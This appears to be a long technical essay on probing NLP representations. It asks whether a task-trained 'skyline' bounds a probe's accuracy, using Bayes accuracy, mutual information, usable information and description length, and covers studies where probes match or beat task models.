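A ranking is less reliable when the difference in accuracy is small. Zhou and Srikumar found that the accuracy of the same classifier could vary by about 8% between training runs on the semantic roles and functions of prepositions. The dataset for that task is small and difficult, and a logistic regression on part of speech should be much more stable, but a single run still gives little reason to trust the 0.2-point difference for English part of speech. Rankings can also change with the measure. Belinkov notes that the order of two representations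 may reverse when they are compared by selectivity instead of accuracy.

The other claim is about how much direct supervision helps. Training the same kind of encoder on morphological tags instead of translations for 2.5 million German sentences raises the linear probe's accuracy by 9.1 points. For German part of speech, the gain is 1.4 points. Both figures involve the same language, source corpus and encoder design, so those can't explain the difference. The number of tags might explain some of it, since 509 morphological tags are harder to learn from the probe's small training set than 54 parts of speech, and the tagger's extra labels should help more when tags are rare. It still seems likely that translation into English prepares an encoder better for German part of speech than for German morphology.

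A better-matched experiment would start with the translation encoder itself, fine-tune it on tags and probe it before and after. The two versions would have the same architecture, the same translation training and the same starting point, and would differ only in the added training on tags. Zhou and Srikumar did this with BERT instead of a translation encoder. These are the results for the top layer of BERT-small, a model with four layers:

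| Task for fine-tuning and probing | Original (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.25 | 94.43 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 92.93 | 94.48 |
| Semantic role of a preposition | 74.22 | 74.57 |
| Semantic function of a preposition | 86.26 | 85.08 |
| Type of question, 50 classes | 81.32 | 89.60 |

Direct supervision adds almost nothing for part of speech here but more than eight points for question types. The probes are nonlinear, so these gains should depend less on linear separability than those in the translation study. Fine-tuning also preserved much of the original geometry. In BERT-base, the distances between labels in the upper layers still correlated above 0.5 with the original distances, and the lower layers barely changed.

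Researchers could also vary the number of labelled sentences used to fine-tune a translation encoder on tagging. If a few hundred raised the probe's score to the tagger's level, the encoder had probably already learned most of the morphology from translation, and its representations needed only a small rearrangement. If it took hundreds of thousands, the encoder probably learned much of the morphology during fine-tuning.

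## Whether any score is a true upper bound: information and usable information

A true upper bound on a probe's accuracy exists, but nobody can measure it by training a model. It is the Bayes accuracy, the best accuracy that any predictor could reach from a given input with unlimited data and computation. It can be below 100%, because some words are ambiguous even to a perfect reader. In "I saw her duck", the last word can be a noun or a verb. If it is a noun in 70% of the situations in which people write this sentence, then nobody who sees only the sentence can be right more than 70% of the time. Let X be the input (a sentence and a position in it), Z the tag in the answer key, and p(z | X) the true probability of tag z. The Bayes accuracy from X is the average of the highest such probability:

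A\*(X) = E[max_z p(z | X)].

### Three inequalities

Let R = f(X) be the representation that the original model computes from the input. Then

accuracy of the probe ≤ A\*(R),

A\*(R) ≤ A\*(X),

accuracy of the task model ≤ A\*(X).

The probe predicts from the representation R and the task model from the sentence X, so neither can exceed the Bayes accuracy for its input, which is the accuracy of the best possible predictor. The Bayes accuracy from R can't exceed the Bayes accuracy from X, because a predictor given X can compute R and then apply the best rule for R.

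The probe and the task model are both below A\*(X), and either may be closer to it. A trained skyline is therefore a lower estimate of the real ceiling, as is every other score on the same test data, including the probe's. The best available estimate is the highest score so far. For example, Word2Tag's 95.55% on part of speech shows that the ceiling is at least about that high. Liu and colleagues' linear probe on ELMo reached 97.31% on the same treebank, so the ceiling is probably at least 1.7 points above Word2Tag's score, although the tag sets may differ slightly.

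The inequalities describe average accuracy over all the text that a test set is drawn from. On a finite test set, a predictor can score above the Bayes accuracy by luck. If the Bayes accuracy is 95% and the test set has 500 words, an optimal predictor will score 96% or more nearly one time in five. On the 54,000-word part-of-speech test set in the United Nations study, chance typically moves a score by only about a tenth of a point, or somewhat more if errors cluster within sentences.

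Both models also need the same input. Suppose the task model replaces rare words with a single "unknown" symbol while the original model reads every letter. The highest accuracy the task model could reach is then lower, and a probe on the original model may exceed even that.

### What a representation can contain

Accuracy depends only on the top guess. Information theory takes the whole probability distribution into account, and it gives the same ordering. The entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z) measures the uncertainty about the tag in bits. Sixteen equally common tags would give 4 bits, while the 16 tags in one English treebank give 3.61. If H(Z | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once R is known, the mutual information between tag and representation is

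I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R).

The data-processing inequality states that no computation on X can increase its mutual information with Z, so I(Z; f(X)) ≤ I(Z; X). In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues add that the two sides are equal if the sentence can be recovered from the representation. Recovering the sentence is itself a computation on f(X), so

I(Z; X) ≥ I(Z; f(X)) ≥ I(Z; f⁻¹(f(X))) = I(Z; X).

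The first and last terms are the same, so every term between them must be equal too. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does.

Mutual information assumes a predictor that already has the true probabilities of every tag in every sentence, so BERT's pretraining on billions of words would not improve its predictions. Pretraining helps only predictors with limited data or computation, which includes every actual probe.

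The equality depends on the assumption that no two sentences, and no two positions in a sentence, produce the same vector. Pimentel and colleagues argue that an exact coincidence is extremely unlikely because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many real vectors. They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The assumption is reasonable for BERT, which reads in both directions. It fails for a single word's vector in a one-directional encoder like those in the United Nations study. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "love your neighbour", but it has the same vector in both because the encoder has read nothing else yet. The vector therefore contains less information about the tag than the sentence does. Layer 0 has the same limitation at every position.

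Even if the sentence can be recovered in principle, it may be hard to recover in practice. *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (2025) reports that encoder-only models, such as BERT, keep more mutual information with the input than decoder-only models, which show a "forgetting" process. If every sentence has its own representation in both kinds of model, the exact mutual information must be the same for both. The measured difference would then reflect how well a practical estimator recovers the words.

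The same reasoning applies to the gap between a probe and a skyline. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, split a probe's average loss, in bits, into

loss = H(Z) − I(Z; R) + D,

where D is the extra loss that arises because the probe's probabilities differ from the true ones. A low loss can thus come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well. Writing the same equation for the task model, with X in place of R, and subtracting gives

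probe loss − task model loss = [I(Z; X) − I(Z; R)] + [D_probe − D_task].

The first bracket is never negative, and it is zero if R determines the sentence. The second can have either sign. If BERT's representation determines the sentence, the gap for a probe on BERT is due entirely to the difference between two approximation errors, not to information that BERT has lost.

### An encoder that copies well and tags badly

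The English autoencoder in the United Nations study shows that encoder states can contain information without making it easy for a probe to use. The autoencoder reproduced its input with a BLEU score of 96.6, so its encoder states together must have preserved nearly the whole sentence, and therefore nearly all the information about the tags. Yet Belinkov and colleagues found that a probe on those states did worse than one on any of the translation encoders, whose models scored only 32 to 49 BLEU on translation.

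| Layer | Part of speech, autoencoder (%) | Part of speech, translation encoders (%) | Semantic tags, autoencoder (%) | Semantic tags, translation encoders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.4 | 87.7–88.0 | 81.2 | 81.8–81.9 |
| 1 | 89.4 | 91.5–92.4 | 84.5 | 87.7–87.9 |
| 2 | 88.3 | 91.3–91.9 | 83.2 | 87.2–87.5 |
| 3 | 87.9 | 91.2–92.3 | 82.9 | 87.3–87.9 |
| 4 | 86.9 | 90.5–92.5 | 82.1 | 87.7–88.6 |

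From layer 1 up, the autoencoder's scores fall with every layer, and at layer 4 its part-of-speech score is below that of its own word embeddings. Yet the decoder can still copy the sentence from the top layer, which would hardly be possible if the encoder had discarded the information. Belinkov and colleagues conclude that learning to translate is important for obtaining useful representations for both kinds of tags. "Useful" is accurate because a representation can contain information that a probe fails to extract.

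However, the copying result applies to the encoder's states as a group, and the probe gets only one of them. The decoder can attend to every position, so no single vector has to hold the whole sentence. To copy "love", the decoder needs the word's identity, which might even be stored at a neighbouring position, but it doesn't need the word's part of speech.

If each layer-4 vector identified its own word, a good enough probe with enough labels could match the lookup table's 91.95%. The actual probe scores five points lower, so either the vector doesn't fully identify the word or the probe couldn't learn to extract the word's identity from 38,000 labelled sentences. Training another probe to name the word at each position would help distinguish these explanations. Shi and colleagues' autoencoder, which had no attention, provides cleaner evidence.

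### Control functions and perfect probes

Pimentel and colleagues propose judging a representation by how much it adds to a simpler version of itself. A control function c removes something from the representation. In their experiments it first maps the vector back to the word it stands for, which discards the context, and then looks up a fixed vector for that word. The information gain is

G = I(Z; R) − I(Z; c(R)) = H(Z | c(R)) − H(Z | R).

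The data-processing inequality implies that the gain can't be negative. Nobody knows the true entropies, so the researchers estimate each from the loss of a trained probe. That loss is never lower than the true entropy, so a better probe always gives a tighter estimate. They therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, and for each estimate they choose the best of 50 neural networks with different settings.

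These are some of their results for part-of-speech tags, in bits of remaining uncertainty. FastText is a standard set of static word vectors. "Word identity" gives each word an arbitrary vector that the probe adjusts during training.

| Language | Training words | Multilingual BERT | FastText | Word identity | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
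| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 |

The estimated gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages studied. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, the gain was positive in all eleven, but at most 0.55 bits, or 12% of the total uncertainty.

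The true gains cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set. The two columns without context also suggest this difficulty. A fastText vector and an arbitrary vector both identify the word, so they contain the same information about its tag. Yet for Tamil, the estimated uncertainty about the tag is 0.47 bits with fastText vectors and 1.57 bits with arbitrary ones. More than one bit of the higher estimate comes from what the probe failed to learn, most likely because many Tamil words in the test set never occurred in training and the probe could not infer their grammar from arbitrary vectors.

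A perfect probe would remove these errors, but it would also make the experiment pointless as a test of BERT. If R determines the sentence and c(R) determines only the word W, the gain of a perfect probe is

I(Z; X) − I(Z; W) = I(Z; X | W).

This is the amount of information that context adds about a tag once the word is known. It is a property of the language and would be the same for any other representation that preserves the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that perfect probes can give insight only into language and that research should turn to "ease of extraction", which they leave undefined.

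The conclusion follows from their definition, but it is also a good reason to reject that definition. Most researchers who compare a translation encoder with a tagger want to know what a modest classifier can do with each set of vectors. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) sums up the outcome of this debate by calling information content and ease of extraction "different objects".

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the information gain and selectivity (Hewitt and Liang's margin over random labels) are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe. This argument is less convincing. Their derivation treats the random labels as independent of the representation, but Hewitt and Liang give every occurrence of a word the same random label, so a representation that identifies the word also determines the label. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was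 only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as high agreement because measuring either criterion by accuracy instead of loss gives similarly low correlations.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to a limited predictor. In its example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader who can't.

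They start from a predictive family V, a set of functions that each turn an input into probabilities for the possible answers. The family could be all linear classifiers, for instance. It must also allow its members to ignore the input. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach,

H_V(Z | R) = inf_{g ∈ V} E[−log₂ g(Z | R)],

and the usable information, or V-information, is the reduction compared with having no input:

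I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R).

If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If V is a smaller family, computation can increase usable information. Decryption does this, and so can an encoder that rearranges a sentence so that a linear classifier can tag it. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the resulting features add no information and only make existing information more usable.

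A skyline can also be expressed as usable information. *Data Checklist* notes that networks fine-tuned without any frozen weights also form a predictive family. If U is the family of networks that the task model's design allows, the skyline becomes I_U(X → Z), the usable information about Z in the raw text X for that large family. The probe's counterpart is I_V(R → Z), the usable information about Z in the processed input R for a small family V.

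In this form, a skyline can be a true upper bound. Suppose that U includes every network made of the original encoder followed by a probe from V. The best member of U is then at least as good as the best such combination, so H_U(Z | X) ≤ H_V(Z | R). If both families can also predict any fixed distribution of tags, as classifiers with a bias term can, it follows that

I_V(R → Z) ≤ I_U(X → Z).

The 2020 taggers nearly meet this condition, because they have the same encoder design as the translation systems and could in principle have learned the same encoder weights. They may not meet it exactly, because the probe combines the states of all four layers, while a decoder of this kind usually attends only to the top one. A task model that consists of the original encoder and the probe, with all weights trainable, meets the condition by construction.

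The bound applies to the best network in the family, though, and training may not find that network. A task model's loss on new text can't be lower, on average, than H_U(Z | X), so its score underestimates I_U(X → Z), just as its accuracy underestimates the Bayes accuracy. When a probe beats a task model of matching design, this is a sign of insufficient data or imperfect training. If the designs don't match, the task model's family may also be too small.

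The two parts of the gap in the tagging study can also be written as differences in usable information. If R_tag is the tagger's representation, the readout difference is I_U(X → Z) − I_V(R_tag → Z), which can't be negative if the tagger's family includes its own encoder followed by a probe. The representation difference is I_V(R_tag → Z) − I_V(R → Z). It compares two inputs for the same family, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the tagger's representation is the better one.

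Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that for families of limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. All the results are in bits, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes as the framework's main strength, because it puts many comparisons on a common scale. Researchers can also compute a value for each word. If a tag has a probability of 1/8 without the input and the probe raises it to 1/2, the word contributes 2 bits. If the probe lowers it to 1/16, the word contributes −1 bit, meaning that the probe would have done better by ignoring the input. Values for individual words would show where a skyline outperforms a probe, which averages hide.

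Some recent work still calls usable information simply "information". *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares fifty pretraining runs of language models, measures the "information content" of representations by the F1 score of a linear probe and finds more of it in larger models. That is a sensible result for a linear probe, but it doesn't show that the smaller models' vectors contain less Shannon information about the sentence.

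### Giving the probe the baseline as well

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the data-processing argument but conclude from it that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. A function that assigns every sentence its own whole number preserves as much information as BERT does, but nobody would choose it for tagging. Hewitt and colleagues use V-information instead.

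They also correct a flaw in the usual comparison with a floor. Imagine a representation that identifies the tag only where the word itself leaves it open. It would lose to a lookup table, because most words are unambiguous, although it contributes exactly what the table lacks. Conditional probing therefore gives the probe the baseline B, such as the static word embedding, together with the representation. The difference from a probe that has only the baseline estimates

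I_V(R → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, R).

With linear probes on ELMo, subtracting the baseline in the usual way gave 0.20 bits for coarse part-of-speech tags on the first layer and 0.16 on the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the second layer's apparent disadvantage was information that the word embedding already supplied. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer model, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers, but the part not available from the embeddings persisted. Conditioning didn't change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

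With a skyline added, the amount that remains to be gained beyond the baseline is H_V(Z | B) − H_U(Z | X). The fraction of the distance from floor to skyline that a representation covers then becomes

[H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, R)] / [H_V(Z | B) − H_U(Z | X)].

The fraction's numerator can't be negative for the best probes, because a probe can always ignore R. When measured with accuracies, layer 0 of the United Nations translation encoders covered −113% of the distance on part of speech. A probe that also had the word's identity should not have fallen so far below the lookup table. The fraction could still exceed 100% if the task model were poorly trained.

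### Information for a learner with limited data

V-information is defined by the best predictor in a family, assuming the researcher has unlimited labels with which to find it. Two representations can therefore have the same V-information even if a probe needs 100 sentences to learn the tags from one and 100,000 to learn them from the other. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) instead defines information in a way that depends on the amount of data. Pimentel and Cotterell had both worked on the 2020 paper, whose conclusion they call unintuitive for settings with finite data.

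Their learner starts with prior beliefs about the probe's weights and updates them on a labelled dataset d_N of N examples. The Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R → Z | d_N) = H_θ(Z | d_N) − H_θ(Z | R, d_N),

where each H_θ is the learner's average loss on data from the true distribution. It can be negative. Suppose Z is the result of a fair coin toss and R that of another, unrelated toss, but the learner begins with the belief that they match two times in three. Without R, its loss is 1 bit. With R, it is ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3, or about 1.085 bits, so R provides −0.085 bits of information to this learner.

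Processing can increase Bayesian information, as it can V-information. The true mutual information is still an upper bound on Bayesian information, provided that the learner's estimate of the overall tag frequencies is at least as good without R as with it. Under standard conditions on the prior, as N grows, Bayesian information approaches the true mutual information if one of the learner's possible probes matches the true distribution, and otherwise approaches the V-information of the learner's family of probes.

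Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 training sets for each language and task, ranging in size from a single example to a whole treebank. On English part of speech, arbitrary word vectors gave much less information than fastText at first but slowly caught up, as expected if both kinds of vector identify the word. On grammatical relations, when labels were very scarce, fastText was already helpful but BERT and its relatives gave negative information. Probes on such large vectors overfitted.

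In this framework, the skyline is a curve, I_θ(X → Z | d_N), for a learner that starts from raw text. As the dataset size N grows, a sufficiently flexible task model should approach I(Z; X), which is a true upper bound. At the size of most probing datasets, the skyline may be far below that bound, and the theory doesn't imply that it will be above the probe.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort of extraction by the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the tags, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible tags, sending n of them without a model takes n log₂ K bits. A probe makes most tags predictable, so they take few bits to send, but Alice also has to convey the probe.

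One solution, the online code, avoids sending the probe's weights. Alice sends a first block of t₁ tags without a model. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(block i + 1 | its representations),

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples shortens the message early, so the code length summarises a whole learning curve in one number.

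The other solution, the variational code, counts the weights directly. Its length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β}[Σ log₂ p_θ(z_i | r_i)],

where α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and the first term is the cost of describing the difference. Training with this loss also removes unneeded units. A probe on ELMo's first layer, which began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, ended with 55 and 35 units for real part-of-speech tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random ones.

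These are the results for the online code on part of speech. The control columns are for Hewitt and Liang's random labels.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Code, real tags (kilobits) | Code, control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but it needs a much longer code for the random labels. Layers 1 and 2 differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy, and which one scored higher changed with the random seed, whereas their code lengths remained clearly different. Description length also distinguishes trained from untrained encoders better than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech experiment, the first layer of trained ELMo scored 97.8% and that of an untrained version 95.7%, while the codes were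 192 and 294 kilobits long.

Voita and Titov compute no skyline. The equivalent in their setup would be the code length for a task model that Alice and Bob train on raw text, retraining from scratch after each block. No code can be shorter, on average, than the uncertainty about the tags that remains given the sentence, which is H(Z | X) bits per tag if the examples are independent. But the task model's code would also include the extra bits needed to encode tags while the model is still learning to predict them.

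Suppose there are 32 possible tags, so each takes 5 bits to encode without a model, and the first 1,000 words are encoded that way. After that, suppose a probe needs 0.4 bits per word, while a task model needs 1 bit per word for the next 4,000 words and 0.3 from then on. For 10,000 words, the probe's code is 8,600 bits long and the task model's is 10,500, even though the task model ends up as the better tagger. For 100,000 words, the probe's code is 44,600 bits long and the task model's is shorter, at 37,500.

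## Cases in which the probe matches or beats the task model

With few labels, a task model that starts from raw text can be less accurate than a probe, even if it would outperform the probe with more training data. Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, found a case of this with two networks of the same design, one trained to translate and the other trained only on the labels.

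### Translation encoders against networks trained on the labels

The labels in the study come from phrase-structure trees. In the phrase "in the capital of the USA", "capital" is a noun. Its parent in the tree is the noun phrase "the capital", its grandparent is the larger noun phrase "the capital of the USA", and its great-grandparent is the whole prepositional phrase. The models must predict these labels after reading only as far as "capital", so they partly have to guess. If the phrase had ended there, the grandparent would have been the prepositional phrase.

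Chang and Rafferty used about 11 million sentences from United Nations documents to train systems that translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and an autoencoder that reproduced the English. Each encoder was a one-directional LSTM with four layers of 500 units. They froze the encoders and gave the top-layer state for each word to a probe with one hidden layer. They trained the probes on about 160,000 labelled words of news, magazine, web and conversational text, and the test set was about as large. They trained 20 probes for each encoder and type of label to average out chance differences.

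The task models were also one-directional LSTMs with four layers of 500 units. They learned from the same 160,000 labelled words as the probes but had no training on translation. Chang and Rafferty trained ten of them for each type of label.

The translation probes beat the task models on parent, grandparent and great-grandparent labels, and their lead grew with each step up the tree. On part of speech, however, the probes scored slightly below the per-word lookup table, and Chang and Rafferty claim no advantage over the task models. The leads seem small, though Chang and Rafferty chart the accuracies without printing the values. A grammar-based parser they also tested was 7 to 9% less accurate than the two recurrent models, apparently on great-grandparent labels. This suggests that the probes' largest lead was about two points.

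Chang and Rafferty think the task models probably had too little training data, while the probes could rely on patterns that the encoders learned from translation. They add that the settings they chose for the translation encoders may not have suited the task models.

The first explanation is plausible, but, as in earlier studies, training on English text alone was not enough. Probes on the autoencoder, which was trained on the same 11 million English sentences, didn't consistently beat the lookup table. The translation encoders' target language made little difference. Probes on the five encoders differed by less than two points on each type of phrase label, although the systems' translation scores ranged from 24.9 to 56.3 BLEU.

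### What the grammar-based parser adds

The parser uses a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for building phrases, each with a probability. Chang and Rafferty trained it on the same labelled text as the recurrent models, with a tree for the part of the sentence up to each word, so it had the same left-to-right view as those models. However, it had to predict a whole tree instead of one label.

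The parser tended to make errors on different sentences from the probes and task models. Chang and Rafferty correlated the models' great-grandparent accuracy on each sentence. The correlation was 0.84 between the translation probes and the task models, but only 0.61 between the parser and the probes and 0.59 between the parser and the task models. Chang and Rafferty infer that the recurrent models learned similar syntax and that their architecture may limit what they can learn.

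Part of the contrast may arise simply because the scores for the recurrent models are averages over many training runs, which removes noise, while the parser is a single model. The probes and task models also learned to predict the same labels, so their similarity need not come from the LSTM design.

On the 50 sentences where the translation probes did worst, the parser was 9% more accurate than the probes and 6% more accurate than the task models. Chang and Rafferty chose these sentences because the probes failed on them, so almost any other model would look relatively better there. However, 16 of the sentences contain an appositive ("Grant, the star baker") or omit a form of "to be" ("He pronounced the homework finished"), while none of the 50 easiest sentences has either feature.

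The parser also predicted every label correctly in a group of sentences where the translation probes did much worse. Some of those predictions may be correct by chance, but they suggest that the best attainable accuracy is higher than the scores of both recurrent models, the task model and the probe that beat it. The task model's score was therefore a poor upper reference here.

### Semantic-tag probes that pass Word2Tag

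In the United Nations study, Word2Tag, the upper bound, scored 91.41% on semantic tags, about three points more than the probes on one-directional translation encoders. When Belinkov and colleagues used bidirectional encoders, the probes on layers 3 and 4 exceeded that upper bound. Both averaged 91.9% across the target languages, and some individual models reached 92 to 93%. Belinkov and colleagues compare these results with the best published tagger, but not with Word2Tag.

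On this comparison's single test set of about 265,500 words, chance typically moves a score by about 0.05 percentage points. Even if errors cluster within sentences, chance is unlikely to explain a half-point lead. Switching to a bidirectional encoder raised the layer-4 probe's accuracy from 88.2% to 91.9%, a gain larger than its original gap to Word2Tag. Much of that gap therefore probably arose because the original encoder lacked access to the words to the right, not because translation fails to teach semantic distinctions. For part of speech, the probes on bidirectional encoders stayed well below Word2Tag.

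Word2Tag was also a weak skyline for semantic tags. Bjerva, Plank and Bos (2016) introduced this task in *Semantic Tagging with Deep Residual Networks* and trained several taggers on 42,599 sentences, about as many as Word2Tag had. Their best network combines word and character information and processes each sentence in both directions. The table compares it with the other systems, including TnT, a statistical tagger from 2000 that relies on counts of tag sequences.

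| System | Labelled training sentences | Per-word floor (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one-directional encoder, layer 4 (2017) | about 42,500 | 82.00 | 88.2 |
| Word2Tag (2017) | about 42,500 | 82.00 | 91.41 |
| Probe on bidirectional encoder, layer 4 (2017) | about 42,500 | 82.00 | 91.9 |
| Linear probe on all layers (2020) | 14,084 | 84.2 | 93.4 |
| TnT (2016) | 42,599 | 84.64 | 92.09 |
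| Best network of Bjerva and colleagues (2016) | 42,599 | 84.64 | 95.15 |

A shortage of labels is unlikely to explain Word2Tag's low score, since a 2016 network by Bjerva and colleagues reached 95.15% with about the same number. That network also gained little from other text, as starting with pretrained word vectors instead of random ones improved its accuracy by only about 0.04 points. The more likely cause is Word2Tag's tuning or its encoder-decoder design, which the 2016 network doesn't use because it labels each word directly.

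All three studies use the same kind of lookup table as a floor, but its accuracy ranges from 82.00% to 84.64%. TnT's lead of 0.7 points over Word2Tag could therefore come from differences in the data or its preparation. The best network's lead of 3.7 points is larger than the 2.64-point range of the floors, so it probably reflects a better tagger.

The 2020 probe's score of 93.4% is two points higher than Word2Tag's, but this win is less certain than the others. The 2016, 2017 and 2020 studies probably use the same test sentences, since all three use 66 tags and their test sets are about the same size (12,168 sentences in 2016 and 2020, and a rounded 12,200 in 2017). But the 2020 lookup table scores 2.2 points higher than the 2017 one, although it learned from only a third as many sentences. Less training data would normally lower that score, so the words or labels must have been prepared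 differently in the two studies. Word2Tag beats its study's lookup table by 9.4 points and the 2020 probe beats its own by 9.2, so the probe has no lead on that measure.

The studies differed in other ways too. The 2020 probe was linear, but it received all four encoder layers at once instead of one at a time. Its encoder was trained on news, talks and parliamentary debates instead of United Nations documents. The tagged example sentences in the studies are mostly news reports, so the newer encoder's training text may have been more suitable.

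If the 91.4% that Belinkov and colleagues give in their running text is the correct score, the 2020 probe only ties with Word2Tag. The 2017 probes of bidirectional encoders are better evidence that a probe can beat this skyline, because they share a test set and a lower baseline with Word2Tag.

### Fine-tuned networks on shifted data

A task model can also lose because the test data differ from its training data. Bjerva and colleagues tested their taggers on a second set of 1,718 words from another corpus, with manually corrected tags. One of their networks beat TnT on the original test set, 94.58% to 92.09%, but lost to it on the second set, 73.73% to 80.73%. Both the text and the source of the labels had changed, so it is unclear which change hurt the network more.

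*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) studies such shifts in image classification. It compares a linear probe trained on a pretrained network's frozen features with the same network after all its weights have been fine-tuned. Both methods used the same pretraining and the same labelled images, so two of the explanations for Chang and Rafferty's result do not apply here.

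They tested each classifier on familiar data, which came from the same source as the training images, and on shifted data. They averaged the results separately over six familiar datasets and ten shifted ones.

| Training data and shifted test data | Familiar: fine-tuned (%) | Familiar: probe (%) | Shifted: fine-tuned (%) | Shifted: probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs; a close replica | 97.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
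| CIFAR-10 photographs; photographs from STL | 97.3 | 91.8 | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| Animals; other types of the same animals | 97.1 | 96.5 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Satellite images of North America; of Africa and Europe | 56.5 | 49.1 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| Sketches; photographs, clip art and paintings | 84.5 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| Average over all datasets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 59.3 | 66.2 |

The fine-tuned networks were more accurate on five of the six familiar datasets, but the probes were more accurate on eight of the ten shifted ones. The two exceptions were test sets that their creators had designed to replicate the training data closely. The sketches were the only familiar dataset on which the probe was more accurate. Kumar and colleagues suggest that their training set, with about 20,000 images, may have been too small for fine-tuning. Without the sketches, the probes still lead on shifted data, by an average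 of 5.0 points instead of 6.9.

The best network of this design can't be less accurate than the best probe, because it could keep the original features. But training selects a network that does well on the training data, and that network may not do well on other data.

Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a simple linear model. A matrix B turns an input x into features, and a vector v turns the features into a prediction, vᵀBx. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds the correct outputs, the training loss is ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², and its gradient with respect to B is

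∇_B L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

For any direction u perpendicular to all the training inputs, Xu = 0, so training leaves the features Bu unchanged. Training does change the features in the directions the training inputs cover, and v adapts to those changed features.

For example, suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, the pretrained feature is also x₁ + x₂, and x₂ is always zero in the training data. A probe only has to learn to multiply the feature by 1, which makes its predictions correct for every input. Fine-tuning changes both the feature and the multiplier v. Starting from v = 0 and taking small steps, it ends with a feature of about 1.27x₁ + x₂ and a multiplier of about 0.79. The fine-tuned model therefore predicts about x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is correct on the training data but wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero.

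The experiments fit this account reasonably well. In the animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167, a modest difference in the predicted direction. A stronger test is to train the linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network. Because v starts close to a good value, the features need to change much less. This method moved them about a twentieth as far and had the best average accuracy on both familiar data (85.7%) and shifted data (68.9%).

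Stopping fine-tuning earlier doesn't make it as accurate as linear probing on shifted data. Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted test data, which favours fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probes. This result depends on good pretrained features, and with a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning could be more accurate on shifted data too.

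### Finding out why the task model lost

A probe's win can have several causes, and they lead to different conclusions about the skyline.

| Cause | What the probe's win means | Additional run |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text or translations behind the representation | Earlier training taught the encoder something useful that the task model didn't learn from the labels | Fine-tune the original encoder on the same labels; it should beat a task model with random starting weights |
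| Too few labels for the task model | Its score is an early point on a curve that is still rising | Train it on more labels; it should catch up with the probe |
| Weak design or tuning | The skyline is too low even for the available data | Train a stronger model on the same labels, without extra text |
| Shifted test data | The probe transfers better to new data, but may be worse on familiar data | Test both on new examples from the training source |

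The effects of extra text and scarce labels are hard to separate because extra text can make up for a lack of labels. In Chang and Rafferty's experiment, the translation data probably helped so much because there were only 160,000 labelled words. To separate the effects, a researcher could train the LSTM from random weights and from the translation encoder's weights, each with few and with many labels. If the two LSTMs are equally accurate with many labels, translation training mainly reduced the number of labels needed. If the LSTM with translation training is still more accurate, it learned something from translation that the additional labels didn't replace.

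The additional labels may already exist. Chang and Rafferty trained on the development portion of their dataset and used part of its training portion only to decide when to stop training. They could have used the remaining labelled sentences to extend the task model's learning curve.

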